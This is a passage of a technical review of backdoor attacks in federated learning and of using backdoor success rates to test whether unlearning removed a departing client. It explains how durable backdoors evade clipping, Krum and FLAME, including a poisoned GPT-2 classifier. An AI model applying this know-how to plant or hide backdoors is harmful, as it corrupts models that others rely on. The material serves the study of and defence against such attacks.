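In one word-prediction experiment, an ordinary attack's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. Neurotoxin's stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. The difference was largest for short triggers made of common words. Shortening the trigger from three words to one reduced the ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 78 rounds to 32 but barely changed Neurotoxin's (123 and 122). However, Dao and colleagues found that the Neurotoxin code used the same data for poisoned training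 and for testing. The success rates may therefore partly reflect memorised examples, and the lifespans could be shorter on new inputs.

Other attacks train the network to represent triggered images like images of the target class. Dai and Li's attack, Chameleon, first trains the network's internal representation so that triggered images of cars lie far from ordinary car images and close to bird images, then trains the final classifier on top. It made backdoors last 1.2 to 4 times as long. In a test of *SPA* (2025), which uses a related idea, three malicious clients attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100 with no defence in place. The success rate stayed above 90% until training ended at round 3,000, so the test does not show when, or whether, the backdoor would fade. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead combines more trigger information so that the global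 model learns a more complete pattern.

A durable backdoor can also survive while a defence is running. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part for 400 rounds under a defence called FLAME, after which only honest clients continued. An attack that kept adjusting its trigger during training retained a high success rate, while the success rates of *BadNets* and Neurotoxin gradually declined. According to *STAIN-FL* (2026), a backdoor's success rate can also level off well above zero.

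Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin and Chameleon worked less well when each malicious client had its own data than when all of them shared one dataset. With different data, the malicious clients' updates point in different directions and together affect more of the weights that honest clients use, so the honest clients' training erases the backdoor more easily.

### Clipping and noise

A server that clips updates sets a maximum length $S$ and shrinks any update $u$ that exceeds it:

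$$u \leftarrow u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

If the server clips each update to norm $S$ and takes a plain average over $m$ equally weighted clients, one client can move the global model by at most $S/m$ in a round. This blocks model replacement if the attacker's scaled-up update is much longer than $S$. A client that takes part in $T$ rounds can still move the model by up to $TS/m$, so clipping offers much less protection against a persistent attacker in a small federation.

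The second defence adds random noise to the average, which obscures each client's contribution. Zhang and colleagues added too little noise to reduce clean accuracy, but the ordinary backdoor's lifespan still fell from 17 rounds to 13 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41. Neurotoxin lost more because it uses weights that honest training hardly changes, and the noise disturbs them more.

Both defences reduce accuracy if they are strong enough to stop a determined attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the two together with 1,000 clients per round. The attackers knew the clipping bound, since the server sends it to every client, and scaled their updates to fit within it. The attack still worked for some trigger sentences when attackers made up at least 5% of the clients in a round. The settings that stopped it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy at ordinary word prediction.

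This trade-off is worse when clients' data differ. An honest client with unusual data can produce a long update, and a tight bound shortens it along with the attacker's. Noise can also erase what only a few honest clients teach the model, such as a rare word.

### Robust aggregation and filtering

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme updates. The median rule takes the middle value for each weight, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. Krum selects one client's entire model. For a round with $m$ models and an assumed $f$ malicious ones, Krum adds up each model's distances to its $m - f - 2$ nearest neighbours. The model with the lowest total becomes the new global model.

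These rules work best when honest models are similar. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) notes that such rules usually assume that clients have similarly distributed data, and that rules strict enough to stop backdoors can seriously harm ordinary training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured word-prediction accuracy without an attacker and found 16.2% with median aggregation and 19.3% with averaging.

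Krum can even make an attack easier. Near convergence, honest models scatter around the current global model in different directions. A backdoored model submitted very close to the global model is therefore closer to its neighbours than the honest models are to theirs. Krum is then likely to select it, and doesn't average it with other models, which would dilute the backdoor. Krum also undermines privacy, because the selected model can reveal its client's training data.

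Filtering discards suspicious updates before averaging. FLAME, for example, groups similar updates, drops those outside the main group, and then applies clipping and noise. When clients' data differ, a filter may discard the update from an honest hospital with unusual patients, and the model then learns nothing from those patients. Filtering also requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

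### BackFed

Published attacks and defences are hard to compare because researchers test them with different numbers of clients, attack schedules and degrees of variation between clients. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to test them under the same conditions. Its code included 14 attacks and 17 defences, though the main experiments covered only some.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ten of 100 clients were malicious and the server picked ten clients at random per round, so a typical round had one attacker. The classes were spread unevenly across clients. The model first trained for 2,000 rounds without an attack. For the next 300 rounds, the malicious clients attacked whenever the server selected them, and training then continued for another 300 rounds without them. The malicious clients put the trigger on 20 of the 64 images in each of their batches, which comes to roughly 3% of the images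 used by all selected clients in an average round.

#### Errors in published code

Dao and colleagues also checked the code released with earlier attacks. Most of it added the trigger after normalisation, a step that rescales an image's pixel values before the network processes it, but a real attacker can only alter the original image. The code for A3FL, an attack that keeps optimising its trigger, also allowed pixel values between −2 and 2 when only 0 to 1 was possible. Correcting this made the attack much less effective. The code for another attack, 3DFed, contained a faulty version of the DeepSight filter that was worse at detecting malicious updates. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *BackFed* concludes that such bugs inflated the reported performance of several attacks.

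#### How attacks and defences fared

The table shows results for a fixed 5 × 5 pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. The repeated-attack column averages the last 30 rounds of the attack. In the single-round attack, the malicious clients used model replacement. Clean accuracy comes from separate runs without an attacker.

| Server's rule | Clean accuracy | Success rate, repeated attack | Lifespan in rounds | Success rate, single-round attack |
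|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 74.8% | 58.2% | 263 | 99.4% |
| Clipping | 73.3% | 48.9% | 127 | 0.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | 82.6% | 20 | 0.8% |
| Krum | 68.2% | 5.1% | 0 | 75.8% |
| Median | 54.1% | 59.5% | 6 | 49.8% |
| Robust learning rate | 27.9% | 11.3% | 97 | 0.0% |

No rule in the table stopped both attacks while keeping the model acceptably accurate. Clipping and the trimmed mean blocked the single-round attack, which relies on scaled-up updates, but did little against repeated small updates. Krum blocked the repeated small updates but did little against the single-round attack, because the scaled-up updates resembled one another and Krum treated them as if they were the majority. The robust learning rate, which adjusts or reverses the step for each weight according to how much clients agree on its direction, blocked the single-round attack but left a model that was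 wrong most of the time.

The lifespans are harder to interpret. Backdoors under the trimmed mean and the median reached high success rates and then faded within 20 rounds, while the one under plain averaging was weaker but lasted 263 rounds. The aggregation rules may not account for the whole gap, because a difference in the global learning rate would produce the same pattern, and Dao and colleagues set that rate to 0.1 for defences that use one. The lifespans also depend on the 50% threshold. Backdoors based on unusual images had a lifespan of zero on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, but their success rate had never exceeded 50.5%.

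The strongest attack, IBA, trains a separate network to generate its triggers. It reached 100% success under plain averaging and stayed above the 50% threshold for 299 rounds, nearly the whole observation period. Part of this success comes from weaknesses that an honestly trained model already has. On CIFAR-10, optimised triggers of this kind succeeded up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. When the success rate before poisoning is already above the threshold, an attack can have a long lifespan even if the model has forgotten everything it learned from the attacker.

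Model replacement also made text backdoors last. When a tenth of the clients were malicious and all of their training data was poisoned, the success rate stayed above 95% for the full 200 rounds after the attack, in both word prediction and sentiment analysis. That is far longer than the 11 rounds in the Neurotoxin experiment, where the server clipped updates and the attacker sent far fewer of them.

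Filters did poorly against the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10. FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time, more often than with no defence. In rounds without an attacker, FLAME discarded 39.3% of honest updates. A version of Krum that discards suspicious updates did best, catching 83% of the malicious ones and lowering the success rate to 12.2%. However, the experimenters gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have.

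According to the ICLR abstract, most attacks need so much extra computation that a server could stop them by enforcing a deadline for updates.

### Two defences from 2026

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid discarding honest clients. It first finds the five layers on which the clients' updates differ most, since a backdoor tends to concentrate in a few layers. It groups clients by their updates to those layers and treats the largest group as trusted. It then checks each client's record over past rounds to correct cases where it trusted a malicious client or flagged an honest one. For each client still flagged as malicious, the server replaces those five layers with the ones from the most similar trusted client, keeps the other layers, and includes the result in the average at 30% of the normal weight.

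Tests of the method used 20 clients in every round, four of them malicious. Against three attacks, including Neurotoxin, the method reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 81.91% to 1.77%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.05% to 87.65%. Across all four image datasets, it flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients. FLAME also stopped the attacks but flagged about 32% of honest clients. Its clean accuracy was 6.75 percentage points below that of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and 13 points below on CIFAR-100.

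FLAME succeeded here but failed in BackFed, although both tests used the same dataset and a fixed trigger. Four attackers who send similar updates in every round may be easier to separate from honest clients than the one attacker in a typical BackFed round. If so, FedSurrogate's results may not hold in large federations with random sampling. FedSurrogate also requires access to individual updates and assumes that most clients are honest.

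The defence by Wehbi and colleagues lowers the weight of suspicious clients instead of excluding them. The server searches for projections of the updates in which a few clients stand out, and combines the results with a reputation score that it revises each round. On German and Belgian traffic signs, the backdoor success rate fell to between 1.1% and 11%, compared with 23% to 76% for two competing defences, while clean accuracy stayed at about 95% to 98%.

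### Consequences for a removal test

A backdoor can't be used to test removal if it never took hold or if it faded before the client left. In the Neurotoxin comparison, the ordinary backdoor was gone after 24 rounds. A backdoor is more likely to last until the removal if the experimenter plants it when the model is near convergence, uses a trigger unlike the honest clients' data and keeps the client training right up to its departure. The last condition is easy to meet in a small federation where every client joins every round.

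A defence can cause the same problem by blocking the test backdoor from the start. FedSurrogate, for example, would probably replace the layers that carry the backdoor while letting the rest of the departing client's update into the global model. The backdoor's success rate would be near zero even though much of the client's influence remained. Switching off the defence would make the backdoor measurable, but the experimenter would then be testing removal from a model trained differently from the one in use.

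## How the backdoor success rate is used to test removal

Researchers who test federated unlearning with a backdoor mostly follow the same procedure:

1. They choose the client that will later leave, put a trigger on a large share of its training examples and give those examples the target label.
2. All the clients, including this one, train the global model by federated averaging.
3. The experimenter measures the backdoor success rate. If it is low, the test stops here.
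4. The server applies the unlearning method.
5. The experimenter measures the success rate again, along with clean accuracy.
6. The other clients train a new model from scratch, and the experimenter measures the same two numbers on it.

In *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) expect a good method to reduce the backdoor success rate from a high level after training to close to random guessing after removal, while keeping clean accuracy close to that of the retrained model. They judge each method by its gap to the retrained model on both measures.

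### Why a trigger gives a clear reading

Accuracy on ordinary test images barely shows whether a client took part in training. In the CIFAR-100 comparison by Romandini and colleagues, including the client changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The remaining clients hold similar photographs, and the model learns from their data nearly everything it learned from the departing client's. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.4 points for each accuracy figure, so a difference this small is a poor basis for a test.

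Only the departing client trains the model on the trigger, so the success rate depends almost entirely on whether that client took part. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues measured a success rate of 94.7% for a CIFAR-10 network trained with a malicious client and 4.3% for the same kind of network retrained without that client. A few dozen triggered images are enough to tell two such models apart, although a formal hypothesis test must also set an acceptable error rate. The experimenter can run the test by adding the trigger to any public photographs, without the client's private data or access to the model's weights.

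These tests assume that the model has learned the backdoor. Jin and colleagues note that the backdoor weakens as the number of clients grows. When they varied the number of clients from 5 to 20, they used only MNIST, the dataset on which the attack worked best. In their main image experiments, they put the trigger on all the departing client's images and trained for 400 to 800 passes over the data to embed the backdoor fully. Published removal tests therefore tend to use tasks where a backdoor is easy to plant.

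### Subtracting the client's updates

The unlearning method by Wu and colleagues runs entirely on the server, so it does not need a malicious client's cooperation. For each client, the server keeps a running total of its past updates. Suppose there are $N$ equally weighted clients, training lasts $T$ rounds, and $u_t$ is the departing client's update in round $t$. The server computes

$$w' = w_T - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t$$

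This treats the client as if it had taken part in every round but returned the global model unchanged. Wu and colleagues also considered averaging over only the other $N-1$ clients. That would enlarge the recorded global updates by a factor of $N/(N-1)$, which distorts the model more when there are few clients.

Subtraction usually damages the model, because the other clients' updates depended on the ones now missing. The server repairs the damage by knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The damaged model is the student and the old global model is the teacher. For each unlabelled image $x$, the server adjusts the student to reduce

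$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_{\text{teacher}}(x)/\tau)\,\big\|\,\sigma(z_{\text{student}}(x)/\tau)\big)$$

Here $z$ stands for a network's raw scores for the classes, $\sigma$ turns them into probabilities, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A high temperature $\tau$ flattens the probabilities, so the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher gave relatively high probabilities.

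A backdoored teacher behaves normally on images without the trigger, so the student does not learn the backdoor from those images. On MNIST, the repaired model stayed free of the backdoor as long as fewer than 10% of the distillation images carried the trigger.

In the main experiments, ten clients with similar data took part in every round, and one of them was malicious from the start. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common type of image network, averaged over five runs.

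| Model | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the malicious client | 78.3% | 94.7% |
| After subtraction alone | 26.6% | 0.0% |
| After subtraction and distillation | 79.1% | 3.9% |
| Retrained without the malicious client | 77.8% | 4.3% |
| Backdoored model, trained further by the other clients | 78.4% | 93.0% |

Subtraction alone gives the lowest backdoor success rate, but it leaves the model useless. The model classifies barely a quarter of ordinary images correctly, compared with a tenth for random guessing. A network that is damaged enough no longer recognises anything, including the trigger. Judged by success rate alone, subtraction would look like the most thorough removal in the table, so clean accuracy has to be reported as well.

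Subtraction does not always cause this much damage. On MNIST, it left a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a backdoor success rate of 0.1%. On IMDB film reviews, where the trigger was a sentence at the start of the review, the figures were 91.6% and 5.6%. These models still work, so their low success rates are much better evidence that the backdoor is gone.

Wu and colleagues argue that subtracting the attacker's updates guarantees complete removal of the backdoor, since only those updates introduced it. But the honest clients' updates, which stay in the model, also depended on the attacker's, so the argument is not a proof and the support for the method comes from the measurements.

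#### What happens if the client just leaves

The last row of the table, labelled "Forgetting", is a control in which the remaining clients continue to train the backdoored model on their own clean data and the server does not try to remove anything. The success rate fell by only 1.7 percentage points, so the client's absence and the natural fading of the backdoor cannot explain the drop to 3.9%. The backdoor faded more on MNIST, where the success rate fell from 98.9% to 77.2%, but fading was never enough to explain the drop after removal.

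#### More than one malicious client

In two further experiments on MNIST, the test result depended on which clients had trained the model on the trigger. Four malicious clients each trained with one part of a larger trigger, and all used the same target label. After the server removed one of them, that client's part no longer activated the backdoor by itself, but the complete trigger still did. The server had to remove at least two clients before the complete trigger stopped working. A correct removal can therefore leave a working backdoor if other clients trained the model to give the same response, so an experimenter should plant the test backdoor through the departing client alone.

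In the other experiment, each of the four clients had its own trigger and target label. Subtracting one client's updates did not lower the success rates of the other three backdoors. Distillation then lowered those rates as well, even though the clients that planted the backdoors were still in the federation. A model retrained without the removed client would presumably have kept the other three backdoors, because their clients would have planted them again.

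Distillation thus erases backdoors indiscriminately, and the 3.9% in the table reflects both steps. A useful control would be to plant a second backdoor, with a different trigger, through a client that stays. If an unlearning method erases both backdoors, it is removing backdoors in general, not the departing client's influence.

### Reversing the client's training

Halimi and colleagues have the departing client reverse its training. It maximises the loss on its own data, $F_i(w)$, within a fixed distance $\delta$ of a reference model:

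$$\max_{w} F_i(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w - w_{\text{ref}} \rVert \le \delta$$

The limit is needed because the usual loss functions have no maximum, so a client that raised its loss without restriction would soon end up with something like a random network. If a step takes the model outside the permitted region, the client moves it back to the nearest point inside, a procedure called projected gradient ascent.

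The reference model is the average of the other clients' latest models. The departing client never sees those models individually, but with $N$ equal clients it can work out their average from the global model and its own last submission, $w_i$:

$$w_{\text{ref}} = \frac{N w_T - w_i}{N-1}$$

Halimi and colleagues set $\delta$ to a third of the typical distance between the reference model and a random network.

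With both five and ten clients, on MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate was high before removal and about as low as the retrained model's afterwards. With five clients on MNIST, the model reached a clean accuracy of 95.3% and a backdoor success rate of 11.38% after one round of repair by the remaining clients. Retraining took more than five rounds to reach similar results. The evaluation also included tests using flipped images and membership inference.

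Halimi and colleagues' main charts show the backdoor success rate after one repair round but clean accuracy after five. These measurements come from two different models, so the charts don't show whether either model has both good accuracy and no working backdoor. Halimi and colleagues also plot both measures round by round for five clients, which largely answers this concern for their own experiments. In general, both numbers should come from the same model, because a backdoor can return during the repair.

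#### Backdoors that return during repair

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2023) observed such a return in *An Empirical Study of Federated Unlearning*. They compared several methods in a federation of five clients with similar data, where the departing client had a 3 × 3 trigger on 90% of its images. On CIFAR-10, the client left after 100 rounds. Unlearning took 10 rounds, and the remaining clients trained for another 30. Before the client left, clean accuracy was 76.5% and the backdoor success rate was 98.4%.

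| Method | Clean accuracy / success rate after unlearning | After 30 more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 79.6% / 9.5% | 79.6% / 10.1% |
| Continuing without the client | 79.9% / 84.5% | 80.0% / 48.8% |
| Projected gradient ascent | 56.7% / 0.0% | 80.5% / 10.0% |
| FedEraser | 40.1% / 5.9% | 80.3% / 10.2% |
| Training on random labels | 70.3% / 12.7% | 80.6% / 9.3% |

In the last method, the departing client trains on its own images with random labels before leaving. Immediately after unlearning, gradient ascent looked best by backdoor success rate, but its model had lost about 20 percentage points of clean accuracy. Thirty rounds later, gradient ascent, FedEraser and random labels all matched the retrained model on both measures. The model that only continued training without the client did not match the retrained model. Its backdoor still worked about half the time on CIFAR-10, and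 on MNIST the success rate was 95.7% after 20 rounds.

The results changed when the client left after only 20 rounds of CIFAR-10 training. Gradient ascent again suppressed the backdoor at first, but during the repair the success rate climbed back to almost 100%, although the departed client contributed nothing and none of the remaining clients had triggered images. When Nguyen and colleagues also cut the unlearning phase from ten rounds to two, training on random labels also failed. FedEraser passed the test in every case.

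Gradient ascent had evidently stopped the trigger from working without erasing what the network needed to respond to it. Ordinary training then made the trigger work again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw a similar recovery after their single-round attacks. A removal test should therefore keep measuring the success rate until the repair is complete and the rate has settled.

### Removing a client from a language model

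*HermesHFL* (Sun, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to GPT-2, a small language model, which ten clients trained to sort bank customers' questions into four categories. The clients sent their updates to three intermediate servers, and a central server combined the results. The clients used LoRA, a technique that keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains only a small set of additional ones.

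The experimenters appended "cf" sixteen times to each of one client's 200 questions and assigned all the questions to the same category. In round 2, this client asked the federation to remove its influence. The paper's own method raises the loss on the client's data while avoiding directions that conflict with the other clients' updates. It also allows the client to rejoin later.

| Strategy | Success rate in round 1 | Round 2 (removal) | Round 5 |
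|---|---|---|---|
| HermesHFL | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain gradient ascent, rejoining allowed | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Removal without rejoining | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| FedOSD | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Retraining | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request ignored | 97.3% | 90.9% | 100% |

With all five removal strategies, the backdoor success rate is far below the rate when the removal request is ignored, and the differences between the strategies are negligible. Every rate in the paper fits a test set of 375 triggered questions, the number left when the target category is excluded from 500 questions split equally among four categories. If the test set is that size, the final difference between 0.0% and 0.5% is two questions. The experiment supports the conclusion that each strategy disabled this backdoor, but it gives no grounds for preferring one strategy over another, because all five final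 rates are at or near zero.

The ignored request is a useful control, but a weaker one than the "Forgetting" row in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The poisoned client may have kept training after the federation ignored its request, which would explain the rise to 100%. If so, the control does not show how far the rate would have fallen if the client had only stopped training. Sun and colleagues also measured clean accuracy on the same task in separate runs without a backdoor, and the five strategies scored between 93.7% and 94.5%. Removal is therefore unlikely to have ruined the model, but these figures come from different models than the success rates in the table.

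### Comparing with the base rate

An unlearned model should have about the same backdoor success rate as a model that never saw the trigger. That rate is seldom zero, because such a model still misclassifies some images as the target label. The retrained ResNet misclassified 22.2% of ordinary images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 2.5% of the images. The measured base rate was higher, at 4.3%. Some pairs of classes are easy to confuse, and one of the backdoors in that study made the model label trucks as cars.

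With only two classes, every error produces the other label, so the base rate should be close to the ordinary error rate. The retrained model for film reviews was wrong on 7.6% of ordinary reviews and had a base rate of 8.9%. An unlearned model that scored 0% on this test would be avoiding one of the labels in a way that the retrained model does not, so the score would not show a more complete removal than retraining.

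Random guessing, the standard that Jin and colleagues mention, is also only a rough guide. On CIFAR-10 it would give a success rate of 10%, more than twice the base rate of the retrained ResNet, so a score of 10% under the same conditions would still need an explanation.

The three success rates are easier to compare on a common scale:

$$\text{remaining share} = \frac{\text{rate after removal} - \text{base rate}}{\text{rate before removal} - \text{base rate}}$$

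The value is 0 for a model that responds to the trigger no more than the retrained one does, and 1 if removal achieved nothing. In the ResNet experiment, it was about 0 after distillation and 0.98 when the other clients continued training. In the CIFAR-10 federation of Nguyen and colleagues, it was 0.44 after 40 rounds of continued training. The value measures the response to the trigger, not the fraction of the client's influence that remains. It becomes unstable if the backdoor barely worked before removal, because the denominator is then close to zero.

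#### Allowing for chance

The base rate varies between retrainings, so a single retrained model is an unreliable reference. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), a study of models that analyse computer code, therefore reports the success rate of models trained without poisoning and its standard deviation. If an attack's average success rate is no more than one standard deviation above this reference, the study finds no clear evidence of a backdoor and leaves the result out of its ranking.

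An experimenter could apply the same rule twice in a removal test, expecting the success rate to be above the threshold before the client leaves but not afterwards. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold because, if the base rate follows a bell curve, about one in six models without a backdoor would exceed it by chance.

#### Measuring the same images without the trigger

A success rate above the base rate can also come from ordinary errors. Wu and colleagues distilled the backdoored model into an untrained network. With MobileNet, a compact type of image network, the distilled network's success rate was 14.7%, compared with 4.9% for the retrained model. Part of the backdoor may have passed to the new network, but that network was also much less accurate on ordinary images (68.4% against 77.8%), so it may just have mistaken more images for the target class.

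To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can run the same test images through the model with and without the trigger and compute the difference between the rates at which it classifies them as cars. If the rates are 14% without the trigger and 15% with it, the trigger has almost no effect. If they are 5% and 15%, the trigger still works on about a tenth of the images.

Damage to the model can raise the success rate as well as lower it. In the MNIST experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the departed client later rejoined the federation. When it did, the retrained model had a success rate of 94.2% but a clean accuracy of only 23.6%. The target label was 9, and the model was apparently labeling most images as nines, with or without the trigger. Checking its predictions on untriggered images would have shown this.

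### Errors in computing the rate

Leaving images of the target class in the test set inflates the rate, as in the failed pixel-pattern attack that still scored 10%. Let $q$ be the share of test images that belong to the target class, $a$ the share of those that the model labels correctly despite the trigger, and $r$ the true success rate on all the other images. The experimenter will report

$$\text{reported rate} = qa + (1-q)r$$

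With ten equal classes and $a = 1$, a true rate of 95% becomes 95.5%, which hardly matters, but a true rate of 0% becomes 10%. The error is therefore largest when the true rate is low, which is where a removal test is used to judge whether anything is left.

The figures from Nguyen and colleagues look like an example. Their retrained models had backdoor success rates of about 10% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets with ten classes. The retrained MNIST model had a clean accuracy of 99.1%, so ordinary mistakes could not have produced a rate of 10%, but the target label was 9, and about a tenth of the test images are nines. Wu and colleagues' retrained MNIST model had a success rate of 0.3%.

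If the target class was indeed included, the 0.0% measured after gradient ascent on CIFAR-10 means that the model had stopped giving the target label to triggered images, even when that label was correct. Gradient ascent could plausibly have this side effect, because nine-tenths of the departing client's images had the trigger and the target label, and the client had just trained the model to get them wrong. The repair rounds then raised the rate to 10%, in line with the retrained model.

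The 11.38% that Halimi and colleagues report for MNIST is also surprisingly high for a model that classifies 95.3% of ordinary digits correctly. They excluded images of the target class, nine, when inserting the trigger. The figure could be a trace of the backdoor, or the test images could have included some nines anyway. Their main conclusion holds either way because it depends on a comparison with a retrained model that they measured in the same way.

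That comparison is the best protection against this kind of mistake. If $a$ is the same for all the models, subtracting one rate from another removes the term $qa$, and the factor $1-q$ cancels in the formula for the remaining share. A fixed pass mark, such as "below 5%", lacks this protection, because even a properly retrained model would fail it if the test set included the target class.

#### Which images carry the trigger

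Some experiments put the trigger on images of every class except the target, and others on images of a single class, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Dao and colleagues point out that Neurotoxin's evaluation used one source class and one target class, while most other studies used all the classes. On CIFAR-10, a single class provides 1,000 test images and the non-target classes together provide 9,000, so the single-class rate is less precise. Its base rate also depends heavily on which two classes are used, since a model confuses trucks with cars far more often than with frogs.

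Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin's code tested the backdoor on the poisoned training data. The same error could hide a failed removal. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the images that the departing client trained on, so the model might stop giving those images the target label but still respond to the trigger on new ones. The experimenter should measure the backdoor success rate on images that no client used in training.

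Adding the trigger after normalisation matters less in a removal test than in research on attacks, because the test only needs a mark that no other client's data contains. But the code must add the trigger at the same stage in training and testing. If it adds the trigger before normalisation in training and after normalisation in testing, the network receives two different patterns, and the mismatch could be mistaken for successful removal.

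#### Models that generate text

A classifier either gives the target label or does not, but a model that writes text can express the attacker's answer in many ways, so the experimenter must decide what counts as a success. For backdoored models that repair computer code, *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* counts an attack as successful only if the output exactly matches the attacker's chosen patch.

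Exact matching can make a removal look much more effective than it is. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, describes a model whose backdoor makes it reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that". If the model says "We are sorry" instead after removal, an exact match counts the backdoor as gone. According to the post, one technique that appeared 95% effective by the usual measure may have been only 46% effective, and another fell from 30% to 1%. The lower figures also account for whether the model is still useful on normal inputs. For such models, the experimenter needs to count reworded versions of the attacker's answer as successes, and to apply the same rule to the model before removal, the model after removal and the retrained model.

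## The success rate as a statistical audit of the server

The removal tests described so far assume an honest experimenter who runs the whole federation and can retrain a reference model. A departing client can do neither, but it still needs to check whether the server removed its influence, because the server can save work by ignoring the request. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses backdoors as a statistical test for someone in this position.

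The setting is a company that collects data from many users, trains a model centrally and answers queries with it. Some users each choose a secret trigger and a target label at random. They add the trigger to part of their data, change the labels of that part to the target label and upload everything. After asking the company to delete their data, they send the model $n$ triggered inputs and count the hits, which are the inputs that receive the target label. Many hits suggest that the company is still using a model trained on their data.

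### Two hypotheses and two errors

The test compares two hypotheses. Under $H_0$, the server deleted the user's data, and each query is a hit with probability $q$, which is the base rate. Under $H_1$, the server kept the data, and the probability is $p$, the success rate of a working backdoor. The user accuses the server if there are at least $c$ hits. If the queries are independent, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, and the two possible errors have these probabilities:

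$$\alpha = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k} \qquad\qquad \beta = \sum_{k=0}^{c-1} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of accusing an honest server (Type I error), and $\beta$ is the chance of clearing a server that kept the data (Type II error). With a fixed number of queries, a stricter threshold for accusation lowers $\alpha$ but raises $\beta$. The user therefore chooses an acceptable $\alpha$ first, then makes enough queries to bring $\beta$ down.

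The user can estimate $p$ by trying the trigger soon after training, before requesting deletion. To estimate $q$, the user can query the model before uploading any data, or try a different random trigger that the model has never seen. Estimates from a few queries are rough. Even if none of 30 queries is a hit, $q$ could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. Sommer and colleagues point out that overestimating $q$ and underestimating $p$ is safe, because the calculation then understates the power of the test.

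### An example with five queries

Suppose that $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.8$, and that the user makes five queries and accuses the server at three or more hits. Then

$$\alpha = 10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 = 0.0086$$

$$\beta = (0.2)^5 + 5(0.8)(0.2)^4 + 10(0.8)^2(0.2)^3 = 0.0579$$

The user would falsely accuse an honest server 0.9% of the time and miss a violation 5.8% of the time. Other thresholds give a different balance:

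| Accuse at | False accusations | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more hits | 41.0% | 0.03% |
| 2 or more | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 or more | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 or more | 0.05% | 26.3% |
| 5 hits | 0.001% | 67.2% |

A user who accepts at most 1% false accusations should therefore set the threshold at three hits. The formula printed as Theorem 1 by Sommer and colleagues gives a threshold of two, because it lets the user clear the server at $k$ hits only if the probability of $k$ or fewer hits, given deletion, is at most $1 - \alpha$. In the example, that probability is 91.9% for one hit and 99.1% for two. Since the limit is 99%, the user would clear the server at one hit and accuse it at two. The rate of false accusations would then be 8.1%, about eight times the stated limit. The correct threshold is the smallest $c$ for which the probability of $c$ or more hits, given deletion, is at most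 $\alpha$.

The mistake matters less with more queries, because each possible number of hits is then less likely. It also seems limited to the printed formula, since the error rates the paper reports for its CIFAR-10 experiments match the correct threshold.

### Results with 30 queries

In the main experiments, 5% of the users each planted a trigger in half of their own data. For CIFAR-10, this meant 25 of 500 users, each with a trigger of four random pixels. Clean accuracy was 90.54%, compared with 91.03% without triggers. Sommer and colleagues also tested a dishonest server that used Neural Cleanse, a backdoor defence that reconstructs likely triggers and retrains the model to ignore them. The table shows the results for 30 queries and a false-accusation limit of 0.1%.

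| Data | Classes | $q$ | $p$ | Missed violations | $p$ with defence | Missed violations with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 7.75% | 95.67% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 75.90% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 10 | 10.98% | 95.60% | 3.2 × 10⁻²² | 66.61% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 0.08% | 93.87% | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ | 85.16% | 2.4 × 10⁻²³ |
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 26.49% | 95.64% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | not tested | not tested |

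On CIFAR-10 without a defence, the user accuses the server if there are nine or more hits out of 30. The defence lowered $p$ by about 20 percentage points, but the two hypotheses remained easy to tell apart. The base rate $q$ was lowest with 1,000 classes and highest with four.

An error rate of 10⁻²⁴ is too small to observe in an experiment. Sommer and colleagues calculated it by putting the average $p$ and $q$ into the binomial formula, but individual users differ from the average. On CIFAR-10, a single user had a 3.8% chance of a missed-violation rate of 0.1% or more. When three users pooled their results, this chance fell below 0.001%.

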